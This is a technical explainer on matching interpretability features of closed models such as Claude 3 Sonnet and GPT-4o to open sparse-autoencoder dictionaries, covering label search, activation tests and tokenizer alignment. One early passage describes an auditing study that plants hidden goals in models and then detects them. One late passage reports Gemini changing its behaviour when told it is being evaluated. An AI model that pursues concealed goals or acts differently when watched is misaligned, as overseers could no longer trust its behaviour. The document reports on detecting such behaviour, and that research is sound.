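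$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_\star = \mathbf{D}_\star\,\mathbf{E}(\mathbf{h}_1,\mathbf{h}_2,\mathbf{h}_3,\mathbf{h}_4)$$

The feature activations here come entirely from the panel. If the fit gives a feature a strong direction in the target, something in the target varies with that feature in the panel models. This is a weaker result than finding the feature in the target itself.

The fit left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained, and 73% in Qwen's. For Qwen, this fell to 53% when Qwen was itself a member of the panel. Wu and Che train a second SAE on the unexplained part to find features that the panel lacks. They tested this by secretly giving the target models odd goals, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert. With this SAE, a feature for the planted goal ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best candidate from an ordinary SAE ranked twelfth, and the best from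 a crosscoder ranked ninth.

#### What a closed model would have to supply

All three methods depend on the target's internal activations:

| Method | Parts trained for a new model | What the new model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | Its own encoder, decoder and biases | Activations on text aligned with the other models |
| Universal activation interface | Two linear adapters | Activations at about 10,000 matched text positions |
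| Reference feature atlas | One linear decoder | Activations on ordinary text that the panel also processes |

Wu and Che list the need for activation access as a limitation of their method. Outsiders don't have that access to Claude or GPT-4o, so they can't run any of the three methods on those models.

The companies could run these methods themselves, or release activations on a sample of public text and let others do it. Each list of activations would reveal the model's number of dimensions, which Anthropic has withheld for Claude 3 Sonnet. Even then, the methods would produce a new set of features for Claude rather than translate the published ones. To link a new feature to Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, someone would still have to compare the two features' activations on the same text, and outsiders have only a few shaded excerpts for the published feature.

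## Matching by the meaning of published labels

Labels are the easiest evidence to match on, because outsiders can compare them without running either model. The procedure turns each label into numbers that represent its meaning, then searches the open dictionary for the labels closest to that of the closed model's feature. Since a label gives so little information about a feature, the results are only a shortlist of candidates for stronger tests.

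### From labels to similarity scores

The first step is to collect the labels the company has published for the closed dictionary and all the labels for the open one, which Neuronpedia supplies for many models. Recording who or what wrote each label and how large its dictionary is also helps, since both affect the wording.

The second step is to rewrite every label in one style, because stock phrases can make unrelated labels look alike. An example is "references to" in Anthropic's label "Descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge". The most thorough remedy is to have one language model relabel the features in both dictionaries from examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides a prompt for this. The prompt gives the labelling model ten documents on which the feature fired, with the active tokens marked, and ten on which it didn't. The model must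 then name the most specific property that the first ten share and the other ten lack.

For a feature in a closed dictionary, the documents on which it doesn't fire are missing. A matcher can substitute excerpts from other features in the same dictionary, but the feature may fire on some of those too. If the company published a label without any excerpts, a language model can only tidy the label's wording, and any detail it adds is a guess.

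Next, a sentence-embedding model converts each label into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Such models learn to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of closed label *i* and open label *j*. Feature directions are compared with the same measure, but these vectors come from the embedding model, not from Claude or Llama, so it doesn't matter that the two language models have different numbers of dimensions. However, $S_{ij}$ measures only how similar the two descriptions are.

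### Choosing a match

The last step is to pick a partner for each closed feature. The simplest rule takes the *nearest neighbour*, the open label with the highest similarity:

$$m(i) = \arg\max_j S_{ij}$$

This always returns something, even if the open dictionary has no suitable feature. The *mutual nearest neighbour* rule adds a check in the other direction. It accepts the pair only if *i* is also the closest closed label to *j*:

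$$j = \arg\max_k S_{ik} \quad\text{and}\quad i = \arg\max_l S_{lj}$$

The extra check is weak when there are few closed labels to compare. OpenAI described ten GPT-4o features in detail, so each open feature is compared with only ten closed labels, and a poor match can easily pass.

*One-to-one assignment* uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing that has the highest total label similarity while using each open feature at most once.

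*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) applies a stricter rule to directions and activations. The rule links any two features whose similarity reaches a threshold, such as 0.7. An *exclusive* matching then keeps a link only if neither feature has another link.

The rules differ most when features don't correspond one to one, which feature splitting makes common:

| Rule | One closed feature corresponds to several open ones | Several closed features correspond to one open one |
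|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Keeps the closest and drops the rest | Gives them all the same partner |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | Keeps at most one | Keeps at most one and leaves the rest unmatched |
| One-to-one assignment | Keeps at most one | Keeps at most one and moves the rest to worse partners |
| Exclusive matching | Returns no match | Returns no match |

Several narrow Claude features will often correspond to one broad open feature, and nearest neighbour handles that case best. One-to-one assignment handles it badly, even between two dictionaries for the same model. When Paulo and Belrose compared the two rules, the features that did better under nearest neighbour were those whose best partner was already assigned to another feature. Near-ties are also a problem for one-to-one assignment. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritise consistent features,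 describes an experiment on artificial data in which the SAE had twice as many features as it needed. The SAE learned several good versions of each true feature, and small differences between runs changed which versions the algorithm paired.

A concept can also be matched to a group of features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares an image model's features with concepts that people had marked in pictures. Allowing several features per concept gave better scores than one-to-one matching for all four types of SAE tested.

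For two open dictionaries, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calculates what fraction of a feature belongs to each counterpart. The method weights each feature by its average squared activation and uses optimal transport to distribute that weight over the other dictionary. Suppose a broad feature splits cleanly into two narrow ones, which account for 64% and 36% of its squared activation. In this ideal case, the method assigns those same fractions of the broad feature to the two narrow ones. Their activation similarities to the broad feature are the square roots, 0.8 and 0.6, so a nearest-neighbour search would report only the first. Companies don't publish average squared activations, so outsiders can match a closed feature to a group of features but can't calculate the fractions.

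### A worked example

Three of Claude 3 Sonnet's published features overlap enough to complicate matching by label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, from the 34M dictionary, fires most strongly on references to that bridge. The other two are from the 1M dictionary. The transit infrastructure feature responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and the tourist attractions feature responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge.

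Suppose an open dictionary offers four candidates. **The open labels and all the similarities in this table are invented.**

| Claude feature | Bridges and tunnels | Famous landmarks | San Francisco Bay Area | Trains, buses and ferries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Transit infrastructure | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Tourist attractions | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

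Nearest neighbour pairs both the Golden Gate Bridge and transit infrastructure with "bridges and tunnels", and tourist attractions with "famous landmarks". The mutual rule keeps the matches for the Golden Gate Bridge and tourist attractions but leaves transit infrastructure unmatched, because "bridges and tunnels" is closer to the Golden Gate Bridge. One-to-one assignment moves transit infrastructure to "trains, buses and ferries", for a total of 0.71 + 0.64 + 0.83 = 2.18. The next-best assignment pairs the Golden Gate Bridge with the Bay Area and transit infrastructure with "bridges and tunnels", for a total of 2.17, so a slight rewording of one label could reverse the result.

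Exclusive matching depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.7 it returns two pairs, the same two that the mutual rule returns. At 0.6 it returns none, because every possible pair then has a competing match.

Suppose the open "bridges and tunnels" feature actually fires on engineering text about girders and load limits, while the Bay Area feature fires on most of Anthropic's Golden Gate excerpts. The Bay Area feature is then the better match, but nearest neighbour, the mutual rule and one-to-one assignment all miss it because the other feature's label contains the word "bridges".

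The narrow gap between 0.71 and 0.66 suggested that the match might be wrong. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, prove a condition for trusting a nearest neighbour. If every score could be wrong by up to ε, the gap between the best and second-best candidates can shrink by at most 2ε, so a gap larger than 2ε guarantees that the best candidate stays the best. They prove this for distances between activation patterns, but the arithmetic works for any score. If rewording a label can move its similarity by up to 0.03, the gap has to exceed 0.06. The tourist attractions match passes, with a gap of 0.43. The Golden Gate Bridge (0.05) and transit infrastructure (0.04) matches fail, so a careful matcher would keep two candidates for each.

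The condition covers noise in the scores only. A label can win by a wide margin and still describe the feature wrongly.

### Where labels mislead

Labels carry information about features when one model writes them all from comparable evidence. In *Position*, GPT-4.1 labelled paired features from two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, then rated the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with dissimilar directions typically got low ratings. One such pair consisted of a feature for LaTeX maths symbols and one for Go and Rust code. Pairs with similar directions often had nearly identical labels.

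That experiment started with pairs of features whose similarity was known and tested whether their labels agreed. A matcher has to infer similar features from similar labels, which is much less reliable because almost any label fits many features in a large dictionary.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compares features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 over ten million tokens and lists the measured similarities beside labels written by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is an old model and many of its labels are poor, so the examples below show what can go wrong but not how often it would with a current model.

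#### Vague labels

Some labels are so general that they are fairly close in meaning to hundreds of others. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose Neuronpedia label concerned web development instructions. The feature responded to code in the Dart programming language, and texts written to fit the label did not activate it. In a label search, this feature would be a candidate match for many closed features about computing.

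One correction is to subtract each open label's average similarity to the *n* closed labels:

$$S'_{ij} = S_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} S_{lj}$$

In the invented example, "bridges and tunnels" averages about 0.60 and the Bay Area label averages 0.43. The corrected scores for the Golden Gate Bridge are 0.11 and 0.23, so the Bay Area feature now ranks higher. However, the correction also penalises an open feature that truly corresponds to several closed ones, as a broad feature should after splitting. Averaging over a large set of unrelated labels would reduce this problem.

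Larger dictionaries also produce higher match scores by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports that even untrained SAEs matched human concepts better as their dictionaries grew, so it measures trained SAEs by their improvement over untrained ones. Similarly, a best label similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of a true match when it comes from a million open labels than from 16,000.

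#### Labels with different authors or sources

The labels for the closed and open dictionaries usually come from different writers, and even a single model is inconsistent in the labels it writes. Balcells and colleagues traced one feature through six layers of GPT-2, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. GPT-3.5 gave it six different labels, ranging from the word "panic" to a sense of urgency or crisis. A search by label could easily miss that these were nearly the same feature.

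A feature's label also depends on the texts used to write it. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares SAEs for machine-learning papers with SAEs for astronomy papers. Some pairs of features had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95 but labels with little overlap in meaning. Ten such pairs had an average activation similarity of 0.91, so the paired features were active on much the same inputs. Their labels probably differed because each described examples from its own field. Rewriting the labels in one style wouldn't fix this, but relabelling both features from the same collection of texts might.

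#### Labels at different levels of detail

In GPT-2, a feature labelled as people's names had a correlation of 0.976 with one labelled as the name "Don". They fired on nearly the same tokens, so at least one label was too broad or too narrow. Matching by label would probably pair the "Don" feature with some other feature whose label contains a specific name.

Sometimes labels differ in detail because the features themselves differ, as when a smaller dictionary has only a broad feature for the concept. A smaller dictionary may also represent the concept through a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Neither label mentions New York City, so a search for the nearest single label would probably miss the pair.

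#### Similar wording for different triggers

A matcher is most likely to be misled when two features have similarly worded labels but fire on different text. In GPT-2, a feature labelled "technology-related terms and concepts" and another for terms about digital technologies, tools and platforms had a correlation of only 0.208. Two other features had labels about seriousness and urgency that differed only in using "or" instead of "and", but both were active on just 49% of the tokens where at least one was active.

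Short labels also leave out conditions. One Claude feature fires on a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. The label "typos in code" would be close in meaning to an open dictionary's label for typos in general. Cao and colleagues tested a harder case with features for sums such as "5+3=". One feature might fire whenever the first number is 5 and another only for a different set of sums, but "addition" describes both. Volunteers judged that matches based on activations captured these distinctions better than matches picked by a language model.

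A label can fit two features almost equally well even when their activations are only moderately similar. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a group of matched features with an average activation similarity of 0.40. Replacing each feature's label with its partner's lowered the correlation between predicted and actual activations by only 0.07.

### Checking the neighbours

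Anthropic's maps of neighbouring features allow a second check. If two features correspond, the features around them should cover related topics. The maps come from Claude's decoder directions, so they contain information that the feature's own label lacks.

The matcher lists the *k* features closest to the closed feature on its map, which form the set N(*i*). For each open candidate, the matcher computes the *k* features with the highest decoder cosine, which form N(*j*). The score compares the labels of the two sets:

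$$C(i,j) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a \in N(i)}\;\max_{b \in N(j)} S_{ab}$$

A candidate's score is the average similarity between each neighbour of the closed feature and whichever of the candidate's neighbours is most similar to it. The score needs a baseline, such as the average score for randomly chosen open features.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature's closest neighbours include other San Francisco sights, such as Alcatraz. In the invented example, the "bridges and tunnels" feature might have neighbours for dams, steel beams and road construction, while the Bay Area feature might have neighbours for Oakland, Silicon Valley and Los Angeles. Comparing neighbours would favour the Bay Area feature. It would also help with the word "immunity". The map around Claude's immunology feature has clusters for vaccines and for diseases that weaken the immune system, and a cluster for legal and social immunity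 well apart from them. An open "immunity" feature whose neighbours are about prosecutors and diplomats belongs with the legal cluster.

That example also shows why *k* should be small. Legal immunity still appears on the immunology map, so a wide enough neighbourhood would include both meanings. The maps also distort distances, because two dimensions cannot preserve all the distances in a space with far more dimensions.

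A poor neighbourhood score doesn't rule out a match. The open dictionary may be too small to have a feature for Alcatraz. Anthropic's 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge, while the 1M dictionary has nothing similar in that area. Lan, Torr and colleagues found that distances between matched features agreed only weakly across two Gemma models. It is therefore reasonable to look for neighbourhoods with the same general theme, but not to expect their neighbours to be in the same order.

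### Label searches in practice

No published study appears to have matched a closed language model's dictionary to an open one by embedding the labels. The procedure above combines steps that researchers have used separately, and nobody has measured its success rate on Claude or GPT-4o.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested Anthropic's main claims on Llama 3.1 8B because they couldn't inspect Claude 3 Sonnet. They assumed that different models learn similar features. They extracted and steered features but had difficulty telling thematically similar ones apart. A label search would return groups of such similar features, so separating them requires another kind of evidence.

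*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena et al., 2026) comes closest to a demonstration, though in a vision model. The researchers trained an SAE with 8,192 features on SigLIP, the image encoder in Gemma 3. To label a feature, they gave the encoder a blank white image, added the feature's direction to its activations and prompted Gemma to describe the image. They also produced labels from the images that activated each feature most strongly, and from both kinds of evidence together. They kept the best label for each feature and discarded features whose best label scored badly, which left about 5,000 features.

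They then embedded the labels and searched them for concepts that earlier work had reported as unique to DINOv2, a vision model trained without language. The search found a SigLIP feature apparently for depth, labeled as blurred, out-of-focus backgrounds, and another for perspective, labeled as converging lines. Ferrando and colleagues call these findings "anecdotal". Two hits from a targeted search don't provide an error rate, and similar descriptions don't establish that the SigLIP and DINOv2 features respond to the same images. The result still weakens the claim that only DINOv2 has such features, because one good counterexample is enough to challenge it.

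The same study suggests a way to screen open labels before a search. Labels based on top images often described an animal in the foreground when the feature seemed to represent the background, such as the branches around a bird. Labels produced by steering on a blank image avoided this mistake. When the two methods gave a feature similar labels, as measured by the cosine of their embeddings, the label based on top images tended to score better in tests. A matcher could label each open feature both ways and give less weight to features whose two labels are dissimilar.

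## Matching by running the published texts through an open model

A label search produces a shortlist of open features, which a matcher can test on the published excerpts. Researchers who have both dictionaries can correlate two features over any text. When one dictionary is closed, the matcher has only the few texts the company published, with shading that shows where the closed feature fires. The matcher runs those texts through an open model and looks for features that fire on them. Because this ranks every feature in the open dictionary, it can also find candidates that the label search missed.

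### Scoring every open feature

Matching starts with excerpts on which the closed feature fires strongly. The excerpts Anthropic publishes are short, and some begin partway through a word. A model's activations on a token depend on all the text before it, so it is better to find the original document and run the whole passage through the open model.

The next step is to collect control texts, which should resemble the excerpts in source, format and length but lack the concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge, they might include passages about other bridges, passages about other parts of San Francisco, and copies of the excerpts with "Brooklyn" in place of "Golden Gate". For GPT-4o's features, whose excerpts come partly from chat logs, some controls should be ordinary chats.

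The matcher then runs both sets through the open model and its SAE and reduces each text to one number per feature. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the maximum over tokens. If $g_j(t)$ is the activation of open feature *j* on token *t*, the pooled value for text *x* is:

$$p_j(x) = \max_{t \in x} g_j(t)$$

The order of pooling and applying the SAE matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tried pooling the model's activations before applying the SAE and lost features that fire on only part of an item. Text length also matters, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high maximum.

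Finally, the matcher scores how well each feature separates the excerpts *P* from the controls *Q*. A simple score is the share of excerpt–control pairs in which the excerpt has the higher pooled value, with ties counting as half:

$$A_j = \frac{1}{|P|\,|Q|}\sum_{x\in P}\sum_{y\in Q}\Big(\mathbf{1}[p_j(x)>p_j(y)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_j(x)=p_j(y)]\Big)$$

A feature scores 1 if it activates more strongly on every excerpt than on any control, and 0.5 if it doesn't separate them at all. The score depends only on the order of the values, so it doesn't matter that some features have larger activations than others.

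A handful of texts is not enough to identify a matching feature. If a feature ranked five excerpts and five controls at random, all five excerpts would rank above the controls once in 252 tries. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, that could give about 260 perfect scores by chance. With ten of each, the expected number falls to about 0.35. These figures are a worst case, because most features don't activate on any of the texts and so score 0.5.

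Anthropic's researchers searched their own dictionaries in a similar way. Templeton and colleagues often kept only the features that were active on every prompt in a set and inactive on a set of contrasting prompts. One of their examples shows why the contrast is necessary. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features in the 34M dictionary were:

- the Golden Gate Bridge feature itself
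- a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages
- one for phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

An open dictionary may well have its own versions of several of these features, and all of them would fire on most of the published excerpts. A passage about the Brooklyn Bridge helps rule out the two features for the word "bridge", and one about Golden Gate Park helps rule out the feature for the phrase "Golden Gate". Anthropic's Wikipedia sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge, in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, also help rule out any open feature that depends on English spelling.

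Anthropic's all-or-nothing filter is risky when the two models differ, because it would reject the right open feature if that feature missed a single excerpt. With $A_j$, one miss only lowers the score.

### Lining up two tokenizers

Pooling gives one number per text, so the two models can have different tokenizers. The difference becomes a problem when matching depends on *where* in a text a feature fires.

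Claude's addition feature, for example, fires on the name of a function that adds numbers, but not on the name of one that multiplies them. In one pair of test programs, `foo` adds, `goo` multiplies, and `bar` calls `foo` in one program and `goo` in the other. Claude's feature fires on `bar` only when `bar` calls `foo`. Both programs contain `x + y`, so a feature for plus signs in the open model would have about the same maximum activation on both. The matcher has to look at the activations on `bar` to rule that feature out.

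The usual solution is to line up the tokens by their character positions in the original text. *CSD* (2026), which uses one model's predictions to train another, describes the steps:

1. Record the first and last character of every token on both sides.
2. From a point where a token starts on both sides, take one token from each.
3. If one side ends earlier, add its next token. Repeat until both sides end at the same character.
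4. Treat the result as one window, and start the next window from there.

In an example from *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025), one tokenizer splits "formula" into "for", "m" and "ula", and another splits it into "form" and "ula". The shared windows are "form" and "ula". *CSD* counts characters rather than bytes, which avoids a common error. An accented letter or an emoji takes up several bytes, so a matcher who mixed the two counts would misplace every later window.

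Misspellings tend to produce wide windows. Suppose the published display splits "rihgt" into "ri" and "hgt", while the open model splits it into "r", "ih" and "gt". The two splits share no boundary inside the word, so the whole word becomes one window.

A window with several tokens needs a single activation. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses the last token's. If one model has "1989" as one token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the method compares the activations on "1989" and "9". This makes sense because language models read from left to right, so only the last token can reflect the whole number. Ognev and colleagues extended the method to the four models in their shared dictionary. For published shading, the highest activation in the window is probably a safer choice, since a feature may fire on an earlier piece of a word.

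When tokens only partly overlap, *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) divides a token's log-probability among the other model's tokens in proportion to the characters they share. Activations, unlike log-probabilities, don't add up along a text, so anyone adapting this method to match features should take a weighted average of the activations instead of a sum.

Two features that are good counterparts can look different even when the alignment is perfect. Templeton and colleagues describe a California feature that fires most strongly on the text after the word "California", while an open model's version might fire on the word itself. Anthropic's simplified tokenizer adds to the uncertainty, so it is sensible to search with the pooled score and allow a few tokens of slack when comparing positions.

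### Giving common features less weight

Some open features fire on nearly any text. If a matcher ranks features by how strongly they fire on the excerpts, these come near the top whatever the excerpts are about. Good controls remove many of them, but with only a few texts, a common feature can still score well by firing slightly more strongly on the excerpts than on the controls.

Yang and colleagues measured this effect in October 2026 while matching items between systems, such as the same maths problem written for two proof checkers, rather than features between dictionaries. For each item, they averaged the activations of 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B, then looked for the item in the other system with the highest cosine similarity. One of the features, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", fires on 99% of the tokens in The Pile. It was among the five largest contributors to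 the unweighted similarity in 99% of the 2,315 pairs they examined, all of which their final method had matched correctly. Features that fire on more than 1% of tokens supplied 56–91% of the similarity, depending on the task.

Their remedy comes from text search, where *inverse document frequency* stops words like "the" from dominating the results. If feature *j* fires on $n_j$ of the *N* items in a reference collection, its weight is:

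$$w_j = \max\Big(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+n_j}\Big)$$

A feature that fires on every item gets a weight of zero. With these weights, the notation feature was never among the top five contributors, and the share from common features fell to 0–6%.

Yang and colleagues report most results as mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. An MRR of 1 means that the right answer always came first, and a method that always ranked it second would get 0.5.

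| Items matched (Gemma-2-9B) | MRR without weights | MRR with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Maths problems, Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Maths problems, Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Conference terms, Chinese to English | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Categories in two knowledge databases | 0.938 | 0.976 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.449 | 0.464 |

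They also repeated the Metamath and HOL Light tasks with 39 combinations of model, layer and dictionary. Weighting raised the MRR in all 78 runs, by 0.11 to 0.66. It helped least with programs, which often keep the same variable names across languages. With Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the score for programs from 0.448 to 0.442.

For example, the right match for the Chinese word for "fee" was "fee for conference". Without weights, the notation feature supplied 53% of the similarity between the two texts, and the right match ranked 40th. With weights, a feature for "fees and payment structures" supplied 88%, and the right match ranked first.

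The results depend heavily on the choice of reference collection. When Yang and colleagues based the weights on how often features fire in The Pile, the Metamath score was only 0.190, because a feature's frequency in general web text doesn't indicate how common it is in formal mathematics. Using weights from 3,000 other Metamath theorems raised the score to 0.588. For a closed feature about code, a matcher should therefore count how often each open feature fires in a collection of code.

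All the published excerpts for a feature share one concept, so the correct open feature should fire on every one of them. If the reference collection contained only those excerpts, that feature would get a weight of zero. The collection therefore has to include similar texts in which the concept is uncommon.

The weight can then be combined with the separation score:

$$R_j = (2A_j - 1)\,w_j$$

The first factor is 0 for a feature that doesn't separate the two sets and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. This combination can favour features that are too narrow, and nobody appears to have tested it on features from two dictionaries.

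### A test set from Claude's code-error feature

The code-error feature in Anthropic's 1M dictionary has unusually good test material. Templeton and colleagues wrote short texts to find out what the feature responds to, and published several on which it fired and one on which it did not. Each result is evidence against some of the open features that might otherwise look like a match.

| Text | Claude's feature | Open features it counts against |
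|---|---|---|
| Python function that returns `left + rihgt` | Fires | Error messages (the text contains none) |
| The same mistake in C | Fires | Python code |
| The same mistake in Scheme | Fires | `return` statements |
| English directions to "turn rihgt" | Silent | Misspellings in general |
| `1 / 0` in Python | Fires | Typos in code; functions that add |
| A request to print a message −1 times | Fires | Division; code that crashes |

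The Python and C versions both contain the line `return left + rihgt`, so a feature could match both by depending on that exact sequence of symbols. Such a feature should fail on the Scheme version, because Scheme has no `return` and puts the plus sign first, as in `(+ left rihgt)`. The mistake in the last text is the subtlest, because Python would run it without an error and print nothing, and the only problem is that the request makes no sense.

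A feature for source code of any kind would be a wrong match, but it would pass all six tests because it would fire on the five programs and not fire on the English directions. To rule it out, the matcher has to add corrected versions of the programs, with `right` spelt correctly, a nonzero divisor and a positive number of repetitions.

The table gives $A_j$ on the five faulty programs for four invented open features, first with the English directions as the only control and then with the five corrected programs added. Each feature fires with equal strength on every text it responds to.

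| Invented open feature | English directions only | With corrected programs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in code | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Source code of any kind | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Typos in code | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Misspellings anywhere | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The corrected programs separate the code-error feature from the source-code feature. They also inflate the misspellings feature's score from 0.30 to 0.72, because that feature doesn't activate on five easy controls. An average can hide a failure on the one text where Claude's feature is known not to activate, so a matcher should check that text separately.

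Using the corrected programs also assumes that Claude's feature does not fire on correct code. The published Python example supports this assumption, since the paper describes the feature as firing almost continuously from the misspelt variable onwards.

Weighting can also remove the source-code feature. If that feature fires on 990 of the 1,000 programs in the reference collection, its weight is about 0.01, and its combined score is negligible even without the corrected programs. But if the code-error feature fires on 50 programs and the typo feature on only 5, their weights are 2.98 and 5.12, and their combined scores are 2.98 and 3.07. The typo feature scores higher because it is rarer, although it did not fire on two of the five faulty programs. Capping weights at 2.98, the weight of a feature that fires on 50 programs, prevents this by lowering the typo feature's score to 1.79.

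A candidate that ranked first among tens of thousands on eleven texts needs a fresh test, and the published excerpts for Claude's feature provide one. They include array overflows, a claim that 1 equals 2, a string passed to a function that expects an integer, an attempt to write to a null pointer, and programs that exit with an error code. If the candidate doesn't activate on most of these, it is probably a narrower feature than Claude's.

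There may also be no single best match. Templeton and colleagues suspect that Claude has many features for different kinds of error, and an open dictionary might have one feature for typos and another for arithmetic mistakes but none for errors in general. Each would then pass the tests that the other fails, which would be a reason to match Claude's feature to both.

### What the top examples hide

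Top-activating examples show only a feature's strongest activations. Suppose a closed feature and an open feature each fire on 10,000 tokens out of ten million, always with the same strength, and both fire on the 20 tokens highlighted in the published excerpts. Their correlation is 1 if their other 9,980 tokens are all the same, and almost zero if none are. The published excerpts would be identical in both cases, so they can't be used to estimate a correlation over ordinary text.

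The comparison also works in only one direction. An outsider can check whether an open feature fires on the closed feature's top examples, but can't run the open feature's top examples through Claude. An open feature that is much too broad will pass unless it also happens to fire on the controls. For most controls, the outsider also has to assume that the closed feature would not have fired.

A feature's strongest activations can leave out much of what it does, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature has become the standard example. Some readers of Anthropic's paper objected that the feature mostly fires weakly, and that Anthropic's own grading rates a typical text where it is active as irrelevant to the bridge. If they are right, the feature's name describes only a small, extreme part of its activity.

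Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why weak activations are less specific:

- Claude may use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence that a concept is present.
- A feature may fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ones, such as similar bridges.
- The SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or features that aren't quite at right angles may interfere with one another.
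- The researchers' interpretation may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly in weak activations.

They don't expect very weak activations to mean much, and they note that setting them to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. Their main reply is that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and those are highly specific.

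The objection and the reply are compatible. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens about the bridge and with strength 0.1 on 2,000 unrelated tokens. About 95% of its activations are irrelevant to the bridge. But an open feature that fired only on the 100 bridge tokens would still correlate with it at about 0.91, because strong activations influence correlation far more than weak ones. If the weak activations had strength 0.3 instead, the correlation would fall to about 0.60.

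Whether weak activations undermine a match depends on how strong and how common they are. Anthropic's samples from each activation level don't show how common that level is, but a matcher can still run them through the open model and record how often the candidate feature fires at each level. If it fires on nearly all the samples from the top level but few from the lower ones, the evidence supports a match for strong activations only.

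### Running an open dictionary over a closed model's output

Outsiders can also use an open dictionary to analyse text that a closed model wrote. This resembles the matching procedure, but it provides evidence about the text, not about the closed model's features.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* does this with a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and Goodfire's dictionary for it. The researchers gave several models the same prompts and ran the replies through Llama. For each feature, they calculated the share of a model's replies on which it fired, $q_j$, and compared the target model with the highest of the others:

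$$d_j = q_j(\text{target}) - \max_{m \neq \text{target}} q_j(m)$$

On 1,000 chat prompts, the features with the largest differences suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. A language model then judged the replies and found a gap of 20 percentage points. The method also worked fairly well in tests where the researchers already knew the true difference. GPT-5 rated how closely the top five features matched that difference, using a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.75 for film descriptions from different genres and 0.8 for replies written in different tones.

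All of these features belong to Llama. They would fire in the same way if a person had typed Grok-4's replies, and the researchers state that "we are interpreting *data*". In another experiment, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated and gave it coding problems. Its replies showed structured thinking 19 percentage points more often than without the message. This change in behaviour doesn't show whether Gemini has a feature for being evaluated. Similarly, a false statement made by mistake and the same statement made to deceive are identical as text, so a reader model given only the statement will produce identical activations for both.

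Anthropic's published excerpts provide evidence about Claude's features because the shading records activations inside Claude. Without the shading, or at least the knowledge that a particular Claude feature fired on them, they would be ordinary web text. If a researcher asked Claude to write twenty passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and ran them through Llama, the activations would show which Llama features respond to the bridge, but not which Claude features do. Templeton and colleagues sometimes had Claude write the prompts for their searches, but they could run those prompts through Claude's dictionary.

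## Using automated explanations as testable predictions

A closed feature has only a few published excerpts, but a matcher can apply its label to any text. If the feature is labeled "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", its open counterpart should fire on passages about the bridge and not on others. A language model can judge which of thousands of new passages fit the label, and the matcher can check whether the open feature fires on them. Researchers already use this kind of test to measure how well a label, usually called an *explanation*, describes its own feature. Matching applies the test to a label from a different dictionary.

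### How a language model writes a label

In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a typical procedure for labeling features. The procedure collects texts on which a feature fires, puts double angle brackets around the tokens where the feature is most active, and asks a language model what the marked passages have in common. In one set of examples, the marked phrases were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a good label would mention idioms.

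EleutherAI also tried giving the labelling model the strength of each activation, a list of the tokens that the feature promotes in the output, or instructions to reason step by step. None of these additions improved the labels much, and they often made the labels vague. The choice of examples mattered more. Labels based only on the strongest activations were too narrow and predicted the feature's other activations poorly, while labels based on examples sampled across the full range of activation strengths did better.

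Someone matching features can sample excerpts across activation levels for many Claude features, because Anthropic publishes excerpts from each level. For GPT-4o, the published excerpts are the top-activating ones, so a new label based on them will probably be too narrow.

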